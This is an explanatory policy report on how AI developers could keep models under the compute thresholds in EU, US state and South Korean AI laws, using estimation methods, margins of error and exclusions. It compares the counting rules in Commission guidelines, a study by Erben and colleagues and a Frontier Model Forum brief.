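# How AI developers could avoid declaring models by gaming legal thresholds and definitions

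## Which models must be declared, and under which laws

Several governments require developers to declare an AI model once the computation used to train it exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. Above it, a developer must notify a regulator, publish a report or file a statement, depending on the jurisdiction. Most of these duties do not apply below the threshold, so developers have a reason to stay under it. They can build a less capable model, which most legislators would accept. They can also engage in threshold gaming, which means arranging or describing development so that a model falls outside the legal definition even though its capabilities are unchanged.

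### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which together turn an input text into an output. Training searches for good values for these weights. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes the usual steps. The developer picks an architecture, gathers and cleans a very large dataset, and runs pre-training, the long first run in which the model acquires its general abilities. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller, task-specific datasets and applies reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a good score more likely. The article describes post-training as using far less computation than pre-training. That fits the models of 2023 better than recent ones, many of which go through long reinforcement learning.

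During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume. Checkpoints protect against hardware failure, but a developer can also build new models from them. A company can continue pre-training one checkpoint on fresher data, post-train the result in two different ways, and sell the two products under separate names or under one name with a new version number. After a year, it has a tree of saved weights more than a list of models, with computation spent along every branch. A legislator who attaches duties to a model above 10^26 operations has to decide which branches count together, or leave that decision to a court.

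### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out while training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would correspond to the car's speed.

If a developer runs 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that rate in practice, the chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach a total of 10^23 operations in about seven hours, 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 289 days. With ten times as many chips, reaching 10^26 takes about 29 days.

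Legislators care about dangerous capability, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance because it has to budget for chips and electricity, and an inspector can check the figure against records afterwards. Compute also tracks cost, and training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the need for a separate exemption.

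Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, a relationship known as a scaling law. Ability at specific tasks improves less smoothly. The article gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the use of all-or-nothing metrics, but the article argues that these metrics are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong.

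The bigger weakness is that the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. It therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way to update it. On that view, a model that slips under the threshold misses that scrutiny, which may or may not matter.

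### How the thresholds came about

The first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. The order required developers to report models above 10^26 operations to the federal government. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 operations. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, also built around a compute threshold, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Wiener's narrower second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois became the third state when its governor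 signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois threshold mirrors the 10^26 figure in the revoked executive order, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

### What the EU requires

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the lower one, set out in European Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so a model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify, while a sufficiently general model below it may still qualify. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, but at this level they do not have to notify anyone.

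A provider must notify the European Commission once a model's cumulative training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or once it becomes clear that it will. The provider must do this promptly, and within two weeks at most. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models in capability, and classes it as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model). The provider may use the notification to argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

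The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. None of the US state laws has an equivalent provision. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

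### What the US states require

The three state laws share one definition almost word for word. It appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315. A frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York originally defined this last category by compute; Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch to revenue.

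California's training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission but does not have to notify California.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. California requires the report to include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The list does not include training compute, and New York and Illinois did not add it. A reader therefore learns that the developer considers the model a frontier model, but not how much compute the developer counted. If a developer puts its model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, it does not have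 to publish a report, and outsiders have no public document in which to check the calculation.

Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and add summaries of their risk assessments to each transparency report. Every three months, unless another schedule applies, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use. In New York and Illinois, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The listed contents of the statement again concern the company: its names, addresses, owners and contact persons. But the New York State Legislature let the new office that will run the scheme demand further information, and the Illinois General Assembly gave its emergency management agency the same power. Either body could ask for compute figures without new legislation.

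Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, with access to unredacted material. The audit may not catch understated compute figures, because only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, and a company that calculates that all of its models fall below 10^26 operations does not consider itself a large frontier developer.

The penalty clauses also have gaps. In all three states, the main civil penalty applies to large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses the 10^26 threshold must publish a transparency report, but the clause that sets the fine for failing to publish one does not mention smaller companies. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, on top of other penalties. That charge applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term neither state defined. A court would probably read it as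 a frontier model of a large frontier developer, but a defendant could dispute that reading.

Penalties can be much larger in the EU than in California or New York. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the EU maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. California's maximum for the same company is $1 million per violation, and New York's daily charge adds up to $365,000 over a full year.

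### Whether South Korea belongs on the list

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, operators of AI systems trained with a cumulative compute of at least 10^26 FLOP may have to draw up a risk management plan, protect users and report on what they have done. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, adds two criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. If a system must meet all three criteria to be covered, an operator whose system reaches the compute threshold could still dispute coverage on the other two.

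The Act still belongs in the table because it combines a compute threshold with a reporting duty. Its sanctions are light. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won per violation (about $20,000 at the exchange rate the International Trade Administration uses) and reports that the fines do not start until 22 January 2027.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who is covered | What the developer must declare | When | Maximum penalty |
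|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) for a general-purpose model; 10^25 FLOP, cumulative, for presumed systemic risk | Providers placing the model on the EU market | All: public summary of training content. Systemic-risk models: notification to the Commission, serious incidents | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of its becoming known that the model will meet it | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
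| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, critical safety incidents. Large: risk framework, risk summaries | Report at or before deployment; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California. Large: also a disclosure statement | Statement before developing, deploying or operating, renewed every two years; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones (large developers); $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement |
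| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in New York. Large: also a published audit report | Statement from 2027, renewed yearly; framework and audits from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, cumulative, with further criteria | Operators of large-scale advanced AI systems | Report on risk management | In force since 22 January 2026 | 30 million won per violation, according to AlgeriaTech |

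### Enforcement so far

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though without fines for the first year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the EU amended the Act in May 2026 and postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Enforcement against model providers still began on schedule on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing document for an older model may still be lawful.

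The AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, and it asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. These channels are especially important for undeclared models, because a regulator cannot easily ask a provider about a model it doesn't know exists.

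The EU's requests for information went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients when she spoke to the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). When a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

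None of these accounts mentions a case about an undeclared model. That is weak evidence that no such case exists, since letters between the AI Office and a provider need not become public. Outside the EU, there has been little opportunity for such a case. The New York and Illinois duties start in January 2027, and the South Korean ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines during 2026. In California, where SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Any prediction of how a court would treat a disputed compute count must therefore still rest on the legal texts.

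### Avoidance, misreporting and efficiency

If a company releases a model in California that performs as well as its rivals' declared frontier models but publishes no transparency report, outsiders cannot tell why.

The company may have arranged its work to stay under the threshold. It used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but on a defensible reading of the definition, only 0.9 × 10^26 of them count toward the model it released. This is lawful avoidance, since the company has broken no rule and can show its figures to anyone who asks. If the legislature wants to prevent it, the remedy is to word the definition better.

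A company might instead spend 1.2 × 10^26 operations that count on any reading of the law, then report a lower figure or report nothing. This already breaks the law, so better definitions would not help much. Inspectors need records and people willing to talk. California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well leave out the engineer who keeps the compute logs. That engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

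The last possibility is that the company needed only 0.6 × 10^26 operations because its algorithms and data had improved. In that case, nobody has evaded the law. The threshold is out of date, and the remedy is to lower it or add a test that does not depend on compute.

These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Avoidance becomes misreporting when a company reads the definition in a way that no court would accept. The California Legislature excused false statements about catastrophic risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it did not extend that excuse to a failure to publish. A large developer could therefore still be fined for an honest mistake about the count, with the amount depending on the severity of the violation. Efficiency and avoidance are even harder to separate. A company may choose a cheaper training method mainly to save money and partly because it keeps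 the count low, and proving which was the main motive would be nearly impossible.

The state definitions are simple to apply because they don't depend on motive, but they exclude any model below 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's reason for staying under the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model, and it must adjust its threshold when technology requires it. California's process is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

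## How training compute is counted and contested

A developer has to estimate a model's training compute, either from the chips it used or from the model's design, and decide which computations count toward that model. Near a threshold, a defensible choice of estimation method or of which computations to count can determine whether the developer has to declare the model.

The most detailed official rules for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still carried the date 18 July 2025. No later revision has come to light, though one is possible.

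Two other non-binding documents are useful for comparison. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes counting rules that differ from the Commission's in several places. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2024) gives the view of an association of large AI developers.

### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method uses this formula:

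C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is one chip's peak theoretical performance in operations per second, which the manufacturer publishes. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips reach. A developer with several types of chip uses a weighted average for H. If the cluster grows during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

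Suppose a developer runs 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, or about 6.2 million seconds. The European Commission puts an H100's peak at 989 × 10^12 operations a second, so the cluster would perform 2.52 × 10^25 operations at full peak. It would reach the notification threshold of 10^25 at 39.7% utilisation. At 40%, the total is 1.01 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission, while at 35% it is 8.8 × 10^24 and no notification is due.

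Both utilisation figures fall within the usual range for language models, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60%. The Commission assumes 50% in its own example of an H100 run, which would put this run at 1.26 × 10^25. Invoices and data sheets can establish the number of chips, the dates and the peak speed, but only the developer's logs show utilisation. An outsider who knows the size of the cluster and the length of the run can calculate little more than the ceiling of 2.52 × 10^25.

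The developer also has to forecast utilisation, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts. A developer that expects 35% utilisation has nothing to notify on the first day, but it must keep monitoring. After 36 days at an actual 40%, it has used 5.0 × 10^24 operations instead of the planned 4.4 × 10^24 and can see that the full run will exceed the threshold. It then has at most two weeks to notify. It could also stop after 71 days, at 9.9 × 10^24, with a model that is almost exactly as good. Stopping early is hard to call gaming, since the developer did use less compute.

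### Estimating from the model's design

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For a standard language model, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, or weights. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into. A token counts again each time the model trains on it.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which computes the model's output, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about four more operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.8 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.01 × 10^25 operations, the same as the H100 run at 40%.

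This formula leaves out attention, the operations a model uses to relate the tokens of a text to each other. The number of these operations grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They call the difference small, and it is small for a model at four times the EU threshold. But the same relative difference would lift a model from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

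The Commission tries to guard against this by reserving the short formula for "large" models, but its definition of large looks like a drafting error. A model counts as large if its parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000, and every commercial language model has far more parameters than that. The scaling-law paper the Commission cites for the formula applies the test to the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. By that test, the formula becomes unreliable for a model 16,384 numbers wide once inputs approach 200,000 tokens. A provider that trains mainly on very long documents could use the condition as printed to justify an estimate that is much too low, though the provider would still have to meet the Commission's general standard of accuracy.

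### The 30% margin of error

That standard is loose, because the European Commission accepts any method if the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because providers may have to estimate before training ends. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the threshold. A provider that reports 9.9 × 10^24 could have used almost 1.29 × 10^25.

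The margin does not change the threshold, because the Act's presumption depends on the compute a developer used, not the compute it estimated. A provider whose logs record 1.04 × 10^25 is misreporting if it gives 8 × 10^24 as its best judgement.

A harder case is a provider with two credible estimates on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold. For example, it might get 9 × 10^24 from the architecture and 1.1 × 10^25 from the chips, which are within 30% of each other. The provider may choose its method, and the guidelines contain no instruction to prefer the higher result. It can use the lower figure, document its assumptions as the Commission asks, and notify nobody. The Commission could close this gap by requiring notification whenever the upper end of the 30% margin exceeds 10^25. That would cover every model with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, including some whose actual compute is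 below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues point out that every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below the threshold, must record the model's training compute in its technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The office can therefore check the compute count of a provider that has not notified it, if it knows to request the documentation.

### Using both estimates

Erben and colleagues want the developer to report both estimates instead of choosing one. They would compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the threshold. Their evidence comes from 23 models for which companies had disclosed enough to apply both methods. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of two was not unusual.

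The average gap between the two methods, a factor of 1.4, is wider than the Commission's 30% margin. If one method gives 8 × 10^24, the other would give 1.12 × 10^25, which is above the 1.04 × 10^25 that a 30% margin would allow. The two methods should agree more closely for a developer with its full logs than for outsiders using published figures, so the 23 pairs probably overstate a developer's own uncertainty.

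When the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. In the example the mean is 9.5 × 10^24, so the developer would not have to notify even though one of its methods puts the model above the threshold. The proposal is stricter than letting the developer pick the lower estimate but more lenient than using the higher one.

Erben and colleagues are also inconsistent about which mean to use. Their main text uses the geometric mean, but their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean exceeds 10^25. The Commission adopted neither mean, but a legislator who copied the proposal would have to pick one.

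Double reporting would also let inspectors check a provider's honesty, since a company that understates its compute would have to falsify two sets of inputs consistently. But Erben and colleagues would treat the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance only if they were implausibly far apart, for example by more than tenfold. A company that halved one of its figures would stay well within that margin. They suggest further checks, such as estimating compute from electricity use, asking the cloud company that rented out the chips, or comparing the model's test scores with what its declared compute would predict. These checks could expose a training run many times larger than the declared one, but they are unlikely to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25.

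### Which computation belongs to the model

Recital 111 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble describes cumulative training compute as the computation used across all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributed to updating its parameters.

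Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that counts a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public synthetic data | Count it, including discarded samples | Leave it out if other models could use it equally well | No stated rule |
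| Training a reward model | Leave it out | Leave it out, unless the two models train each other | No stated rule |
| Failed experiments | Leave them out | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave it out | No stated rule | Leave it out |
| Safety training | Count it, under the general rule | Count it | No stated rule |
| Sparse models | Count the operations performed | Count active parameters only | No stated rule, but developers may ignore gating networks |
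| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally, with a doubtful exception for binary models | Count every operation equally |
| Small items | No cut-off, but a 30% error margin | Leave out up to 20% in total | Approximate if the total changes by less than 5% |

For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider that applied this narrower definition to the 10^25 threshold would undercount its compute.

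### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it toward training compute, including those for samples the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts.

The rule matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, because the attempts a model writes and learns from are effectively non-public synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count them too, because the attempts depend on the model's current state.

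Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Suppose a developer has spent 7 × 10^24 operations on pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^24 operations, and then trains on a tenth of them, which takes 1.2 × 10^24. The total is 1.22 × 10^25. If the developer applies 6 · P · D and counts only the tokens it trained on, it gets 8.2 × 10^24. The guidelines do not permit that count, but someone who knew only the short formula could use it in good faith.

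In extreme cases, almost all of the compute goes into generating the training data. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a single move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11.

Unlike the Commission, Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is equally useful for training other models, since nobody counts the effort behind human-written text either. An auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a dataset, let alone how many drafts it took. UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. But the researchers concede that Recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation. A recital cannot override the articles of an EU law, but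 courts use recitals to interpret them, so the Commission probably has the stronger argument.

Generating synthetic data can take enough compute to push a model over a legal threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another quarter of that to generate data would reach 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, above a 10^25 threshold.

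Developers could exploit the exception for publicly accessible data. The Commission exempts such data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the internet. That makes sense for data posted by strangers, but the exception, read literally, also covers data that a developer generates, puts online and then trains on. Having to give the data away to competitors will deter most companies, but perhaps not one that is a few per cent over the threshold. The Commission could fix this by limiting the exception to data that the provider neither generated nor commissioned.

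Bought data poses a problem of measurement more than wording. The rule applies regardless of who generated the data, but a provider that bought a dataset, or produced it through another company's paid service, cannot see the chips used to generate it and would have to guess the size of someone else's model to estimate the compute.

### Reward models, failed experiments and recomputation

A reward model scores another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models or the teacher models used in distillation. Epoch AI objects that the quality of the scores determines how well reinforcement learning works, and that a laboratory may generate millions of responses to build a good reward model. A developer could therefore lower its counted compute by using more compute to train the reward model and less to train the model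 it scores. How far a developer could take this substitution is unclear.

The Commission exempts the compute used to train the reward model but does not mention the compute used to run it. Running the reward model contributes to the main model's capabilities, so a provider that follows the general rule should count that compute. Erben and colleagues explicitly count the compute used to run auxiliary models that stay fixed during training. When two models improve each other as they train, Erben and colleagues count the training compute of both. The Commission exempts more than they do, because its exemption also covers value functions, auxiliary models that often learn alongside the main one.

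In many cases the amounts of compute are trivial. Erben and colleagues calculate the compute for one method of training on human or machine preferences, which the Allen Institute for AI used for its Tülu 405B model. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the whole model.

All three sources leave failed experiments out of the compute total. The Commission excludes them because they help a model only through what people learn from them. Counting them would also penalise companies with large research programmes, and nobody could say which of a company's models the compute should count towards. But if weights from an abandoned branch end up in the final model, the compute used to train them does count, which matters for merged models and resumed training.

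The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples of synthetic data, but not the compute used in failed experiments in generating such data. This distinction is awkward because a developer that generates ten batches with different instructions and trains on the best one could describe the other nine either way, and its count would depend on the description. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed to generate them to select the good ones. By that reasoning, a developer that planned from the start to keep one batch in ten should count all ten, and its planning documents would show what it intended.

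Recomputation is less contentious. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude the extra operations because repeating calculations does not make the model more capable. If these operations counted, two developers could train identical models and only the one with less memory would cross the threshold.

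Excluding recomputed operations from the count complicates the hardware formula. With full recomputation, chips running at 53% of their peak perform countable operations at only 40% of peak. An inspector who finds 53% in the logs and 40% in the calculation needs to know that recomputation can legitimately explain the gap, and needs a way to confirm that the developer did recompute.

### Safety training, sparse models and precision

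The compute used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests counts under the European Commission's general rule, because the training changes the model's parameters. Compute used for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) does not count, as long as they are purely diagnostic. A provider could argue that refusal training is not meant to enhance capabilities and so falls outside Recital 111. There is also a policy case for an exemption, since a developer at 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just below the threshold, would otherwise have a reason to skimp on safety training.

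Erben and colleagues advise against exempting compute used for safety, because safety techniques are hard to tell apart from techniques that improve capability, and they often do both. Developers could exploit an exemption by labeling capability training as safety work. It would also do little for honest developers, since the amounts of compute involved seem small. The researchers estimate that all supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, including for safety, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

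In a mixture-of-experts model, a type of sparse model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, and Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, training it on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.8 × 10^26. The Commission reserves the formula 6 · P · D for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, its general formula multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each, which is equivalent to counting active parameters. The lower figure is correct because the other operations never took place. A sparse design therefore makes training more efficient, even when it keeps a model under the threshold.

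Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number, and halving it roughly doubles the chip's speed. All three sources count an operation as one operation regardless of precision. But a developer using the hardware formula has to enter the peak speed for the precision it trained in. If it trains in 8-bit arithmetic, measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak and then enters the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10^12, it halves its total. No reading of the rules supports this, so it would be either a mistake or a false report.

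Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for some experimental models whose weights have only two possible values. Simple additions replace most multiplications in these models, and the researchers suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall to as little as 0.16. They derive this figure from the energy each operation consumes, not from the number of operations. Removing every multiplication and keeping the additions would at most halve the count. A regulator should not adopt 0.16, because a run of 10^25 operations would then be counted as less than 3 × 10^23.

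The EU's wording also leaves a gap for integer arithmetic. The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, while the US states count "integer or floating-point operations". A provider that trained a model largely in integer arithmetic could argue that most of its operations do not count in the EU. The Commission's instruction to ignore differences in floating-point precision does not quite rule out that argument, but adding the words "integer or" to the Act would.

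### Leaving out small items

Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. A developer could then report 9.9 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually used 1.24 × 10^25. They chose 20% by rounding up the error that remained after averaging their two estimates. They argue that a modest error hardly matters because legislators set compute thresholds in tenfold steps.

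This defence works if the threshold is a rough filter for the largest models, but it is weaker for a duty that begins at an exact number. Tolerances also compound. A developer that could omit 20% of its compute and then report the rest with a 30% error might report a true total of 1.6 × 10^25 as just under 10^25.

The Frontier Model Forum is stricter, although it represents the companies that have to count their compute. It accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%, which would in effect raise the EU threshold to about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission sets no cut-off below which small items can be left out, so providers following its rules can rely only on the error margin.

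### Contesting classification in the EU

Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider argue, with its notification, that a model above the threshold is not a systemic-risk model. Providers submit both the notification and the argument to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The provider bears the burden of proof. It can meet this burden mainly by showing that the model does not match the most advanced models in capability. The European Commission asks for test results, or for forecasts if training has not finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model is likely to use. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

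The Commission will not accept a provider's safety measures, whether taken or planned, as grounds for escaping classification. In its view, a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons can cite this in its risk assessment but cannot use it as a reason to skip the assessment.

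The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the standard changes as the leading models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. If a model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and scores well below the leading models, its provider has a reasonable case, which becomes easier to make as that gap widens. The procedure may therefore become more important. Erben and colleagues mention aggressive projections in which hundreds of models exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and many of those would be far less capable than the leading models.

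All of the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument, including assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give the provider access to the file. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds.

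Article 52(2) lets a provider that notifies argue about its model's capabilities, so it does not help one that disputes the compute count. A company that believes it used 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, sends no notification. The disagreement comes to light only if the AI Office asks for the figures. If the office concludes that the model crossed the threshold, the Commission can classify it as a systemic-risk model, with duties that date back to the crossing, and can fine the provider for failing to notify. A provider can reduce this risk by talking to the AI Office during training, which the office encourages. It could also notify and contest the count at the same time, but it would have to meet the duties in the meantime.

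### What the US state laws leave open

The laws of California, New York and Illinois include fine-tuning and other later modifications in the compute count but do not otherwise specify how to calculate it. They give no formula, margin of error or list of exclusions. They also have no counterpart to Article 52(2), so a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its capabilities turn out to be weak.

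Some of these omissions could let a developer report less compute. Epoch AI notes that the revoked federal executive order did not count synthetic data generation, and the state definitions do not mention it. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on training and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data that it keeps private has used 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method. In California, it could argue that generating data is not part of a training run, so its count is 9 × 10^25.

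On other points, gaps in state law hurt the developer. No state law exempts recomputed operations from the count. With full recomputation, chips perform about 1.07 × 10^26 operations to train a model that needs only 8 × 10^25. A strict attorney general could say that this developer has crossed the 10^26 threshold, although the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum would both disagree.

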